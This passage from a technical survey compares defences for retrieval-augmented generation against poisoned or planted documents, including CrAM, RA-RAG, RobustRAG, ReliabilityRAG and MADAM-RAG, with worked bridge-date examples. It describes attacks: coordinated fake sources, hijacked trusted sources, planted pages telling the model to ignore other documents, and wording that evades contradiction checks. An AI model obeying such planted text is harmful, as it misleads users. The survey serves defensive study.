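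The accuracy of the labels matters more than any of this. Pan and colleagues replaced labels based on the retriever's scores with labels that marked exactly the passages supporting the answer. The trained Llama-2-7B's accuracy on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, rose from 34.0% to 62.6%, and the average gain over three test sets was 14.4 points.

Instead of putting such labels in the prompt, a system could drop the documents rated low. Pan and colleagues argue against this because imperfect ratings would remove useful text. Their main comparison is between a model trained to use labels and models without that training that drop documents, so it mixes the effect of training with the effect of keeping the documents. Comparing ChatGPT's results under both methods is fairer, and it did better with labels on six of the seven test sets. The exception was a set of time-sensitive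 questions with irrelevant and outdated documents, where ChatGPT and all six of the other models without label training did better when the system dropped the low-rated documents. Dropping seems better for outdated news, at least.

### CrAM: reducing attention to doubtful documents

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM* (Credibility-aware Attention Modification), change how the model processes the documents. A language model contains many attention heads, 1,024 of them in Llama 3 8B. For each word it processes, a head distributes weights over the words so far, and words with larger weights have more influence on the result. CrAM multiplies the weights on each document's words by a rescaled credibility score:

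$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{s_i - \min(S)}{\max(S) - \min(S)}$$

Here *S* is the set of scores for the retrieved documents. Words outside the documents, such as those in the question, keep a factor of 1. CrAM then rescales all the weights to add up to one. If we use the source priors above as credibility scores and assume a head that attends equally to the five bridge documents and nothing else, we get the following result.

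| Document | Credibility | Rescaled | Attention before | Attention after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 20% | 40% |
| D4 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 20% | 28% |
| D5 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 20% | 24% |
| D2 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 20% | 8% |
| D3 | 0.40 | 0.0 | 20% | 0% |

The two documents that give 1964 now receive 68% of this head's attention. But the rescaling always sets the lowest score to zero, so if three sound documents were rated 9, 9 and 8 out of 10, the third would lose all its weight. If all the scores are equal, the formula divides zero by zero.

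CrAM modifies only some of the attention heads. To choose them, Deng and colleagues took 100 questions, each with one false document among good ones. They suppressed the false document in one head at a time and measured how far the probability of the wrong answer fell. They ranked the heads by this drop and used another 100 questions to decide how many of them to modify. Selecting heads this way improved accuracy for some models. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions was 36.9% with only the selected heads modified, compared with 22.4% when every head was modified.

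The main test used four good documents from Wikipedia and one false news story. In the ideal setting, Deng and colleagues gave every good document a score of 10 and every false one a score of 1. In the realistic setting, GPT-3.5 used its own knowledge to score the documents, and its scores had an AUROC of 0.801. A later section covers the problems with this scoring method. The table gives strict exact match for Llama 3 8B.

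| Method | Natural Questions, ideal scores | Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 scores | TriviaQA, ideal scores | TriviaQA, GPT-3.5 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 16.0% | 16.0% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| Scores in the prompt | 29.9% | 24.2% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Dropping low-scored documents | not tested | 26.6% | not tested | 57.7% |
| CrAM | 36.9% | 30.7% | 64.4% | 62.2% |

Without the false document, the model scored 33.1% and 64.3%. CrAM scored higher than this on Natural Questions, but the false documents contained the right answer, because Deng and colleagues had asked for texts that supported the wrong answer "rather than" the right one. After they blanked out the right answer in the false documents, CrAM scored 33.8% and 63.7%. So with perfect reliability scores, CrAM does about as well as removing the false document.

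With scores from GPT-3.5, CrAM beat dropping documents by a modest 1.4 to 4.5 points across three models and two datasets. Most of the improvement over no defence comes from having usable scores, whichever method uses them. CrAM also needs access to the model's internal weights, so a company that rents a model through an online service usually can't use it.

### RA-RAG: one answer from each source

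Labels and attention changes both need a credibility score. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates this score from agreement among the documents, on the theory that credible documents resemble each other in meaning. It then supplies the score through the prompt or by changing attention. This could easily fail for a single question, because D2 and D3 in the bridge example resemble each other more than any other pair.

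Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, measure agreement between sources over many questions. Their method, RA-RAG (Reliability-Aware RAG), weights each source's answers by its record of agreement. The operator decides what counts as a source, such as a whole website or a single social media account.

The system searches each source separately and gives the model the three best matches from that source. The model writes a short answer from these alone, or "I don't know" if they don't contain the answer. A planted document therefore can't affect how the model reads another source, and one source can't fill all the places in the prompt.

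**Filtering unsupported answers.** Models often answer from memory when they should say "I don't know". In a test on TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B answered "I don't know" in only 51% of the cases where the documents were irrelevant, and gave the right answer anyway in 26%. RA-RAG scores each answer with AlignScore, a model that rates how well a text supports a statement, and replaces answers that score below a low threshold with "I don't know". This raised the share of "I don't know" answers in those cases from 51% to 91%.

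The filter discards right answers that would give a source credit for facts it doesn't contain. In a test with one good source and four mostly false ones that rarely had anything relevant, accuracy was 49.0% without the filter and 53.7% with it. Perfect knowledge of the sources' reliability would have given 54.1%. The filter does not check truth, though. When the documents were false, the model repeated the false answer 76% of the time before filtering and 71% after.

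The system groups answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other according to a language-inference model. Without this step, "November 2018" and "11/2018" would count as different answers and split their votes.

**Weighted majority vote.** Each source *i* has a weight $v_i$. The system adds up the weights behind each group of answers and picks the group with the largest total:

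$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{u} \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\, \mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = u)$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the answer from source *i*, *N* is the number of sources, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if that answer belongs to group *u* and 0 otherwise. Sources that answer "I don't know" add nothing to any group. If all weights are equal, this is an ordinary majority vote.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

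The weights come from a loop that runs before the system is deployed. The loop needs a set of fact-checking questions, which a language model can generate from the documents, but it does not need the answers.

1. Every source starts with a weight of 1.
2. The system answers each question by weighted majority vote and provisionally treats the winning answer as true.
3. A source's estimated reliability $\hat{w}_i$ is the share of its answers that match the winners. Questions on which it said "I don't know" don't count.
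4. Its new weight is $v_i = N\hat{w}_i - 1$.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until the weights settle or it reaches a limit.

The rescaling in step 4 widens the gap between reliable and unreliable sources. A source that is right one time in *N*, the rate expected from picking at random among *N* possible answers, gets a weight of zero, and a less accurate source gets a negative weight.

Hwang and colleagues illustrate the vote with a question about when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* returns, to which the right answer is November 2017. They give the estimated reliability of each of the six sources, and the weights in the last column follow from step 4 with *N* = 6.

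| Source | Answer | Actual reliability | Estimated reliability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I don't know | 0.84 | 0.80 | 3.80 |
| 2 | November 2018 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| 3 | November 2017 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 4.34 |
| 4 | I don't know | 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.88 |
| 5 | 11/2018 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| 6 | I don't know | 0.94 | 0.93 | 4.58 |

An ordinary majority vote picks November 2018 by two to one. The weighted vote gives November 2018 a total of 0.56 + 0.92 = 1.48 and November 2017 a total of 4.34, so it picks November 2017, which is correct.

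The right answer would also have won without rescaling, by 0.89 to 0.58, but by a smaller margin. If a seventh source with an estimated reliability of 0.32 also answered November 2018, the unscaled total for the wrong answer would rise to 0.90, just enough to win. With rescaled weights and *N* = 7, the right answer would still win, by 5.23 to 3.30.

### Nine simulated sources and a thousand

Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG on sources built from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Each source had relevant documents for 60% of the questions. The hardest test used nine sources, with good ones giving true information 90% of the time and adversaries 10% of the time. The loop used 200 questions to estimate reliability, and the researchers measured accuracy on another 1,400. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, averaged over ten runs.

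| Method | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries | 7 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 61.2% | 50.3% | 40.9% | 29.4% |
| Ordinary majority vote by source | 74.0% | 68.6% | 55.7% | 32.7% |
| RA-RAG | 73.7% | 71.7% | 67.2% | 55.8% |
| Weighted vote with the true reliabilities | 74.5% | 71.9% | 67.0% | 55.8% |

Without documents, the model answered 25.3% of the questions correctly. Weighting makes little difference with one adversary, but with seven, accuracy is 23 points higher than with the ordinary vote. RA-RAG does almost as well as a vote that uses the true reliabilities, so the loop must have estimated them well even when seven of the nine sources were mostly false.

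This result is surprising for a method that learns from majorities, but it can be explained by how Hwang and colleagues built the sources. When a source gave false information, it drew one of nine wrong answers at random, independently of the others. With seven adversaries, an average of about 3.9 sources per question give a wrong answer, which is roughly 0.4 votes for each of the nine. The right answer gets about 1.5 votes on average, mostly from the two good sources, so it has more support on average than any single wrong answer. On a given question, two or more adversaries can still give the same wrong answer, which is one reason the ordinary vote was right only 32.7% of the time. But over 200 questions, each good source should match the winning answer more often than each adversary does, which is enough for the loop to start raising the good sources' weights.

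Querying every source for every question would be expensive in a large collection. RA-RAG therefore queries sources from most to least reliable and stops when four have returned an answer other than "I don't know". With 1,000 simulated sources and GPT-4o-mini, this reduced the number of model calls per question from 1,000 to 8.66 and the cost from 9.6 cents to less than a tenth of a cent. Accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. It was 68.9% when the system queried just the four most reliable sources, whether or not they had anything relevant.

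Answering a question took 1.82 seconds with 1,000 sources, compared with 0.32 seconds for plain RAG. Estimating the reliability of 1,000 sources took 14.8 hours on one graphics processor, nearly all of it spent generating and filtering the sources' answers. The loop itself took less than 0.2 seconds. These times seem acceptable for a collection that changes slowly.

### Three real sources

Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and an account on X that shares breaking news. They took the politicians' claims and the verdicts on them from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, and checked the account's posts by hand. The system turned each statement into a yes-or-no question, retrieved 20 results from Google News, and used GPT-4o-mini to answer. The last column, added here for comparison, shows the accuracy of always giving the more common verdict for that source.

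| Source | Statements | Actual share true | Estimated reliability | Verdicts right | Same verdict for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.165 | 0.175 | 94.9% | 83.5% |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.606 | 0.539 | 93.2% | 60.6% |
| User A | 244 | 0.738 | 0.660 | 79.5% | 73.8% |

The estimates rank the three sources correctly and are off by at most 0.08. The verdicts on individual posts are also good for the politicians, but for User A they are only 5.7 points better than calling every post true. Hwang and colleagues attribute this lower accuracy to the lack of other reports on very recent events. The overall estimate can still be close because posts wrongly judged true partly offset those wrongly judged false.

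PolitiFact tends to check claims that are in dispute, so 0.165 isn't the share of all Politician A's statements that are true. Fact-checked claims also tend to have news coverage, possibly including the fact-check itself, which makes them easier to verify than most text in a company's files. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is harder to apply to specialised topics, where few other sources cover the same facts. Three sources are too few to show that the estimates work in general, but they are a useful check on the simulations.

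### When sources copy one another

The loop works if sources make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that three of five sources are unreliable and get the same six of ten fact-checking questions wrong. The other two sources are honest and answer all ten correctly.

If the three unreliable sources each give a different wrong answer, the right answer wins all six questions with two votes, against one for each wrong answer. If they all copy the same false text, the wrong answer wins all six by three votes to two. Their error rate is the same in both cases, but the loop gives opposite results.

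| Sources | Actual reliability | Estimate (and weight) if wrong answers differ | Estimate (and weight) if wrong answers are copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest | 1.0 | 1.0 (4) | 0.4 (1) |
| Three unreliable | 0.4 | 0.4 (1) | 1.0 (4) |

More rounds don't correct the error. In the second round, the copied answer wins by 12 to 2 instead of 3 to 2, and the weights don't change. If only one copying source then gives an answer in actual use, it would outvote both honest ones by 4 to 2. An ordinary majority vote would at least be right in that case.

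The simulation with nine sources would probably fail in the same way if the adversaries coordinated. With five adversaries that always give the same wrong answer, that answer would get about 2.7 votes on an average question and the right one about 2.5. So the good results for five and seven adversaries depend on the adversaries not coordinating their wrong answers. In *PoisonedRAG*, by contrast, all five planted texts for a question support the same false answer.

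Older algorithms that estimate reliability from conflicting claims share the problem. *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* (2026) analyses four of them against a coalition of fake sources that all assert the same false value. CRH has a small safety margin against a single fake source but none against a coalition. In CATD, the coalition's total weight grows in proportion to its size. In ACCU, each extra supporter strengthens an answer as long as its estimated accuracy exceeds 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of possible false values. If there are nine, a fake source with an estimated accuracy just over 10% still strengthens the coalition's answer. The paper also notes that honest sources can split their votes by writing a name in different ways, while a coalition can use one spelling throughout. RA-RAG's grouping step should reduce that disadvantage.

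Innocent copying has the same effect on the count. If three independent sources are each right 70% of the time and agree on one of two possible answers, they justify a confidence of about 93%. If two of them copied the third, the right figure is still 70%. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulates many reports that all derive from one piece of evidence, and finds that methods that assume independence get rapidly worse as the number of reports grows. The simulation builds in the dependence, so it shows how large the error can become but not how often it occurs with real models.

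One proposed remedy is to stop rewarding agreement as such. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) tests a group of sources that all repeat the same generic statements. This group received the highest reliability score under a majority-based method and a very low one under peer prediction. In general, peer prediction over several questions credits a source for agreeing with others on the same question and subtracts the agreement expected between answers to different questions, so sources that always say the same thing gain nothing. But D2 and D3 agree on a specific date for a specific bridge, and peer prediction would probably reward them if they agreed in this way on many questions.

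Looking for copying is more direct. Two sources that repeatedly make the same unusual mistake probably have a common origin, and the system could count them as one. Two sources that share a correct answer may both simply be right, so the system has to know which answers are mistakes. In the example with five sources, a few questions with verified answers would show that the three agreeing sources were wrong. Verifying answers brings back some of the manual fact-checking that RA-RAG was designed to avoid, but a small verified set seems worth the effort wherever outsiders can add sources.

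### When someone takes over a trusted source

An attacker who can't create enough fake sources may try to take over a reliable one. Hwang and colleagues name hacked accounts as a limitation of their method, because a hacked source keeps its old weight until the next update. Suppose all five bridge sources vote and have the following estimated reliabilities, which are invented like the rest of the example.

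| Source | Estimated reliability | Weight | Normal answer | Answer after the archive is hacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government archive (D1) | 0.9 | 3.5 | 1964 | 1972 |
| Newspaper (D4) | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1964 | 1964 |
| Organisation (D5) | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1951 | 1951 |
| Blog (D2) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1972 | 1972 |
| User (D3) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1972 | 1972 |

Without the attack, 1964 wins with 6.5, against 3.0 for 1951 and 1.5 for 1972. After the attack, 1972 wins with 5.0, and the other two years have 3.0 each. The ordinary majority vote also gets this wrong, but weighting makes the archive a more valuable target because its vote counts seven times as much as the user's.

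Hwang and colleagues suggest updating the estimates continuously. That would help if the attacker filled the archive with false statements, but it would do very little if the attacker changed only the page about the bridge. If the archive had been right on 180 of 200 fact-checking questions and one of those answers became wrong, its estimated reliability would fall from 0.900 to 0.895 and its weight from 3.5 to 3.475. A source's estimated reliability is an average over many statements, so it can't show that one of them has changed. To detect the altered page, a system has to compare it with other documents about the same bridge, for instance by mapping which documents contradict each other.

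## Voting and consistency among separately read documents

In plain RAG, all the retrieved documents share one prompt, so a planted page can contain a false year along with an instruction to ignore the other pages, or a claim that the archive's date is a known misprint. Isolated answering stops one document from affecting how the model reads another by giving each its own prompt, much as RA-RAG does for each source. In the bridge example, the model would give the same answers from D1, D4 and D5 whatever D2 and D3 contained.

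The system then has to combine the answers. RA-RAG weights them by each source's record. The methods below don't need a record because they compare the documents retrieved for one question, but they depend on the good documents agreeing with each other. A model that reads one document at a time also can't answer a question that needs facts from two documents.

### RobustRAG: voting on words

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which splits the retrieved passages into small groups, by default of one passage each, and has the model answer from each group separately. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a majority vote among these answers. Suppose nine clean passages produce six votes for the right option and three for another. One planted passage can raise the other option's total only to four, so the right option still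 wins. In general, if the right option leads by more than *k′* votes among the clean passages, *k′* planted passages can't overturn it.

Free text is harder to count, because the same answer can be worded in different ways. One of RobustRAG's solutions is to vote on keywords. It extracts the distinct keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and keeps those that reach a threshold:

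$$\mu = \min(\alpha n,\ \beta)$$

Here *n* is the number of answers other than "I don't know", and α and β are settings. The model then answers the question again using only the surviving keywords. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3. With ten answers the threshold is 2, so a new word that comes from a single planted passage is removed. With the five bridge documents the threshold is 1, so 1951, 1964 and 1972 all survive, and the model must choose among three years with no context. Raising α to 0.4 would remove 1951 but leave the other two.

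The other solution works while the model is writing. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and produces one token at a time. RobustRAG computes these probabilities separately for each passage, adds them up and picks the token with the highest total. A planted passage can add at most 1 to any total. If the two highest totals are too close, RobustRAG can instead use the token the model would have chosen without documents.

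### What the certificate covers

RobustRAG's certificate is a lower bound on the quality of the answer to one question. It holds whatever an attacker writes in up to *k′* passages, wherever they rank and however much the attacker knows about the system. To compute it for keyword voting, Xiang and colleagues start from the clean passages that would remain after an attack. Some keywords in these passages will pass the vote whatever the attacker does, some can't pass, and the attacker controls whether the rest do. They run the model on every combination of the keywords that the attacker controls and record the worst answer.

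This calculation requires clean passages and the reference answer. It can show that a system is safe on a certain share of test questions, but a user can't run it to check whether a given answer is safe.

The table gives results for Llama-2-7B with ten passages from Google Search, where the certificate covers one planted passage. RealtimeQA is a set of questions about recent events. A judge model scored the biographies for quality out of 100, and the other figures are percentages of correct answers.

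| Test | Plain RAG, no attack | Keywords, no attack | Keywords, certified | Tokens, no attack | Tokens, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | 61 | 64 | 34 | 61 | 31 |
| Natural Questions | 57 | 56 | 31 | 53 | 36 |
| Biographies | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 | 70.6 | 38.8 |

Keyword voting lowers scores very little on short answers but by about ten points on biographies, because a list of common keywords omits much of a longer text's content. The largest loss on short answers was 7 points, for Mistral-7B with token voting on RealtimeQA. Reading passages in groups of three removed that loss but weakened the certificate.

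The certified figures are much lower than the accuracy under real attacks. On RealtimeQA, keyword voting with Llama-2-7B answered 64% of the questions correctly under a prompt injection, and the attack success rate fell from 97% to 12%. A certificate has to allow for the worst possible attack, and the tested attacks were probably much weaker. With five of the ten passages planted, the certified accuracy fell to zero. Xiang and colleagues accept this limit and argue that even a human couldn't answer reliably from the passages alone if useful clean passages didn't outnumber malicious ones.

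Later tests confirm that the limit matters. When Kim and colleagues ran RobustRAG with Google's Gemini on Natural Questions, with four planted passages for every legitimate one, the attack success rate fell only from 89% to 69%. Their own filter, RAGDefender, reduced it to 2%. RAGDefender can treat a large group of very similar passages as suspicious, which is nearly the opposite of voting. This works against planted texts that resemble each other, but it might also reject honest reports based on the same press release.

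Dahal and Xiong adapted keyword voting to a system that retrieves five passages, and tested it on 100 questions from each of two datasets. With one planted text on Natural Questions, voting reduced the number of responses containing the attacker's answer from 64 to 42. On HotpotQA, voting removed the attacker's answer from 15 responses but introduced it into 15 others. HotpotQA questions need facts from more than one passage, so reading the passages separately may partly explain why there was no net reduction. The original method differs from this adaptation and might have done better.

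RobustRAG is now mainly a baseline for newer methods with guarantees, such as *RAGSentinel* (2026). *PRA-RAG* (2026) instead certifies how far planted passages can shift the meaning of the combined evidence.

### ReliabilityRAG: the largest group without contradictions

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use isolated answers to choose documents, and then let the model read the chosen documents in full.

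1. The model answers the question from each document separately. The system drops every document for which the answer is "I don't know".
2. A language-inference model compares each pair of answers and marks the pair as contradictory if it puts the probability of a contradiction at 0.5 or more.
3. The system draws a graph with one point for each document and a line between every two documents whose answers contradict each other.
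4. It finds the largest set of points with no lines between them, called a maximum independent set. If several sets are equally large, it compares their highest-ranked documents, then the next highest, and picks the set that comes out ahead.
5. The model answers the question from the documents in this set, all in one prompt.

The bridge documents produce the following graph. The last column ranks them by the source priors from the previous section.

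| Document | Isolated answer | Contradicts | Rank by relevance | Rank by source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2 | 1972 | D1, D4, D5 | 1 | 4 |
| D3 | 1972 | D1, D4, D5 | 2 | 5 |
| D5 | 1951 | D1, D2, D3, D4 | 3 | 3 |
| D1 | 1964 | D2, D3, D5 | 4 | 1 |
| D4 | 1964 | D2, D3, D5 | 5 | 2 |

{D1, D4} and {D2, D3} tie for the largest set without contradictions, so the choice between them depends on how the documents are ranked. The model uses the planted pair and answers 1972 if they are ranked by relevance, but uses the true pair and answers 1964 if they are ranked by source.

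What the ranking measures therefore matters a great deal. Xiang and colleagues treat rank as something an attacker can manipulate and don't rely on it. Shen and colleagues argue that a search engine's ranking is a fair sign of reliability, because search companies have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation. Their argument is reasonable for the original order of results from a large search engine, but in their own experiments they reordered Google's results with a relevance model, because the search snippets were often cut off. A relevance ranking would probably put D2 first.

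Rank also matters only in a tie. If one more user post copied D2, the planted set would have three members and would win under any ranking. Shen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a variant that picks the set with the largest total weight. With the source priors as weights, {D1, D4} has 1.65 and {D2, D3} has 0.90. One more user post would raise the planted total to 1.30 and a second would raise it to 1.70, so the attacker would need two extra copies instead of one.

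Step 5 avoids the information loss of keyword voting, but the model no longer reads each document in isolation. An attacker could write a page that tells the model to answer 1964 if the page is the only document and 1972 otherwise. This page would agree with D1 and D4 in the first step and mislead the model in the last. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this kind of attack but leave it for future work.

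### The guarantee and its conditions

Suppose *k* relevant documents include *k′* planted ones, which leaves *m* = *k* − *k′* clean ones. Let $\epsilon_1$ be the probability that the contradiction test wrongly reports a contradiction between two clean documents, and $\epsilon_2$ the probability that it misses one between a clean and a planted document. Theorem 1 in *ReliabilityRAG* has three conditions:

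$$k' \le \frac{k}{5}, \qquad \epsilon_1 < \frac{\mu}{m}, \qquad \epsilon_2 < \frac{(1-\mu)m - 1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m}$$

Here μ and δ are small constants, with μ between 0 and 1/2 and δ between 0 and 1. If the conditions hold and *k* is large enough, the chosen set contains no planted document with probability at least $1 - e^{-O(k)}$, so the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows.

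The proof rules out two kinds of failure. The test could wrongly report contradictions between clean documents, but each such error shrinks their largest consistent set by at most one document. A planted document could join a large set of clean ones only if the test missed its contradiction with every one of them.

With 20 documents, four of them planted, and μ = 1/4, the theorem requires the test to wrongly report a contradiction in fewer than 1.6% of clean pairs and to miss at most about 25% of the real ones. The first limit gets stricter as *m* grows. Shen and colleagues also simulated random graphs with 5% false contradictions, which is more than the theorem allows for 20 documents. Planted documents still almost never got into the chosen set until there were about three among 10 documents or seven among 20. The method therefore seems to tolerate more errors than the theorem covers.

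Both the proof and the simulation assume that the test's errors are independent. If the test misses 20% of contradictions independently, a planted document gets past five clean ones with a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If the same wording makes the test miss all five contradictions, the probability could be as high as 20%. An attacker would look for such wording, and Shen and colleagues found some. The test rarely reports a contradiction between "A" and "A or B", so a planted page could give the answer "1964 or 1972". When they put planted text of this kind in first place, it reached the final set for 72.4% of questions, compared with 61.4% for an ordinary injection. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model often chose the correct alternative.

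### How an honest distractor weakens the guarantee

Under Theorem 2, the chosen set consists of exactly the clean documents if the contradiction test makes no errors and fewer than half of the documents are planted. In the bridge example, the test makes no errors and two of the five documents are planted, yet the result is a tie.

The theorem assumes that clean documents never contradict each other, but D5, a clean document about the other bridge, breaks this assumption. The test correctly marks 1951 and 1964 as contradictory, which leaves only two documents in the true group. If D5 had given 1964, that group would have had three members and won under any ranking.

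The attacker therefore benefits from noise that nobody planted. Six clean documents that agree will outvote four planted ones, but if three of the six are distractors that each give a different year, the planted documents win four to three. Theorem 1 allows for some false contradictions between clean documents, but a single distractor can contradict all the other clean documents.

This kind of noise is common. Shen and colleagues found that only 26% of the documents they retrieved for RealtimeQA questions contained the correct answer verbatim, compared with 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA. Out of ten documents, about two or three on average would support the right answer, so three planted texts that agree could often match or outnumber them. The "I don't know" step removes documents that plainly lack an answer, but D5 would pass because it gives an opening year for a bridge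 of the right name. The RA-RAG tests also showed that models don't always output "I don't know" when they should.

The guarantee covers which documents the system selects, not whether the answer is correct. A set of clean documents that all repeat the same unintentional error would satisfy it.

### Sampling from long lists

The search for the largest set checks every possible combination. With 20 documents there are about a million combinations, which take milliseconds to check, but with 50 there are far too many. For long lists, Shen and colleagues therefore draw small random samples that favour higher-ranked documents. The model answers from each sample, and the system runs the contradiction test and the set search on the samples instead of single documents.

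In the experiments, the system drew 20 samples of two documents each from a list of 50, and each document had 0.9 times the weight of the one above it. If planted documents hold 10% of the total weight, a sample of two has an 81% chance (0.9²) of being clean, meaning that it contains no planted documents. The chance that fewer than half of the 20 samples are clean is at most 2.1%. The contradiction test still has to separate the clean samples from the others.

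With these weights, the top document has about 10% of the total weight and is almost certain to appear in at least one sample. A document at rank 25 has a roughly 28% chance of appearing, and one at rank 50 about 2%. In the tests, an ordinary injection reached the final set for 61.4% of questions from rank 1, 12.3% from rank 25 and 0.8% from rank 50. Low-ranked attacks fail largely because the system rarely reads those documents, and it ignores a correct document at the bottom of the list just as often.

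### Accuracy, attack success and speed

The main tests replaced one retrieved document with a prompt injection, repeated ten times to make it stronger. GPT-4o marked the answers. The table shows accuracy on 500 questions from Natural Questions with ten documents.

| Model | Method | No attack | Planted at rank 1 | Planted at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Plain RAG | 56.2% | 40.0% | 13.6% |
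| Mistral-7B | RobustRAG, keywords | 46.4% | 44.4% | 44.0% |
| Mistral-7B | ReliabilityRAG | 60.0% | 54.8% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Plain RAG | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

When there is no attack, ReliabilityRAG lowers the score slightly or not at all, while RobustRAG lowers it by 6 to 10 points, more than its own paper reported for this dataset. The difference between the two methods is larger for biographies. With GPT-4o-mini and the planted text at rank 10, ReliabilityRAG scored 79.0 out of 100, RobustRAG 61.4 and plain RAG 9.8.

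The sampling version did very well when the planted text ranked low. On RealtimeQA with Mistral-7B and 50 documents, its accuracy was 72% without an attack, 54% with the planted text at rank 1, 68% at rank 25 and 72% at rank 50. Plain RAG's accuracy fell from 67% without an attack to 41%, 20% and 9% at the same ranks. Attacks on the sampling version succeeded about 22% of the time at rank 1 and 1% at rank 50.

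When the planted text was at rank 1, the sampling method had a higher attack success rate than RobustRAG because it relies most on the top document. In this setting, it scored 57.5 on biographies with Mistral-7B, while plain RAG scored 67.9. Sampling by rank can therefore be worse than no defence if an attacker can get a document to the top of the list.

Shen and colleagues also planted several texts at once, always at the bottom of the list. With four of ten documents planted, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of RealtimeQA questions correctly and RobustRAG about 26%. But for this test, the researchers replaced every document that lacked the right answer with a paraphrase of one that contained it. This made the clean documents agree by design, so the test provides little evidence of how the systems perform on collections with distractors.

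Shen and colleagues also reversed half of the contradiction test's results at random, which leaves it with no information and so shows how much it contributes. With Mistral-7B, ten RealtimeQA documents and the planted text at rank 10, accuracy was 51% with the random results, compared with 60% for the intact method and 12% for plain RAG. Most of the gain in this case must come from the other steps, perhaps from dropping documents without an answer and putting fewer documents in the final prompt. The contradiction test mattered more with the planted text at rank 1, where accuracy was 49% for plain RAG, 55% with the random results and 68% with the intact method.

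The extra time is modest. With Mistral-7B on one graphics processor, the median question took 0.61 seconds with ten documents, compared with 0.17 for plain RAG. With 50 documents and sampling, it took 1.32 seconds instead of 0.25. Of the added steps that Shen and colleagues timed separately, generating the isolated answers took longest, at 0.27 seconds with ten documents and 0.38 with 50. The contradiction tests took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds, and the search for the largest set took almost no time.

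### When the minority is right or several answers are valid

Every question in these tests had one correct answer, or one person to describe. RAMDocs, which has several valid answers per question, is harder for any method that looks for a single consistent group. In its Michael Jordan example, the documents that give 1963 and 1956 are both right, but a contradiction test that compares only the years would separate them. ReliabilityRAG would then leave out at least one right answer. If two more documents gave the fabricated 1998, they would form the largest group, and ReliabilityRAG would leave out both right answers. Shen and colleagues concede that their method assumes a consistent majority and may not suit ambiguous questions. They suggest detecting several highly ranked groups, then presenting each view or asking the user what they meant.

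Wang and colleagues tested their own method, MADAM-RAG, on such questions. It also starts from isolated answers, each given by a separate copy of the model (an "agent") that reads one document. Another copy summarises the answers and tries to determine whether they conflict because of an error or because they concern different people. The agents then see this summary and may revise their answers, for up to three rounds. The procedure does not require the final answer to come from the largest group.

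A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one. With Llama 3.3 70B, MADAM-RAG got 34.4% on RAMDocs, only slightly above the 32.6% for a single prompt with all the documents. With Qwen2.5-72B, it got 26.4%, compared with 20.6% for the single prompt. The gain was larger on FaithEval, a set with altered documents and one right answer per question, where Llama's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 43.1%. Only 5.3 points of that rise came from the later rounds of debate, so most of it came from answering from each document separately and summarizing those answers well.

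In two smaller experiments with Llama 3.3 70B, Wang and colleagues varied how many documents supported each answer. In the first, each question had two right answers, one supported by a single document and the other by one to three. As the imbalance grew, accuracy with a single prompt fell by up to 8%, because the model tended to leave out the answer with less support. MADAM-RAG was less affected. In the second, each of the two right answers had one supporting document, and the researchers added one to three documents that supported a false answer. Accuracy with a single prompt fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG's accuracy also fell but remained the highest of the methods they compared.

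In the second experiment, the false answer has more support than either right answer once there are two false documents, so a method that follows the majority would choose it. MADAM-RAG's better results suggest that a model can sometimes recognise a well-supported falsehood, though not reliably. Wang and colleagues made the false documents by swapping names and other details, and did not include prompt injections. An injection might spread through the summary, because the agents' answers are no longer isolated after the first round.

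The minority can also be right when there is only one valid answer. If a bridge opened two years late, many old pages may still give the planned year, and only one may have been corrected. Counting the documents would favour the planned year, and ranking by source would help only in a tie. If the model learned the correct year in training, that knowledge is further evidence that doesn't depend on how many retrieved pages repeat the error.

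## Weighing a document against what the model already knows

Contrastive decoding uses what the model learned in training by having it predict each word of the answer twice, once with the documents and once without them, and combining the two predictions.

A language model's next-token probabilities come from a score for each token, which a function called softmax converts into a probability. Let $z_t$ be the scores at step *t* from the question alone, and $z_t^c$ the scores when the prompt also contains the documents. Contrastive decoding uses

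$$P(y_t) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z_t + \alpha\,(z_t^c - z_t)\big)$$

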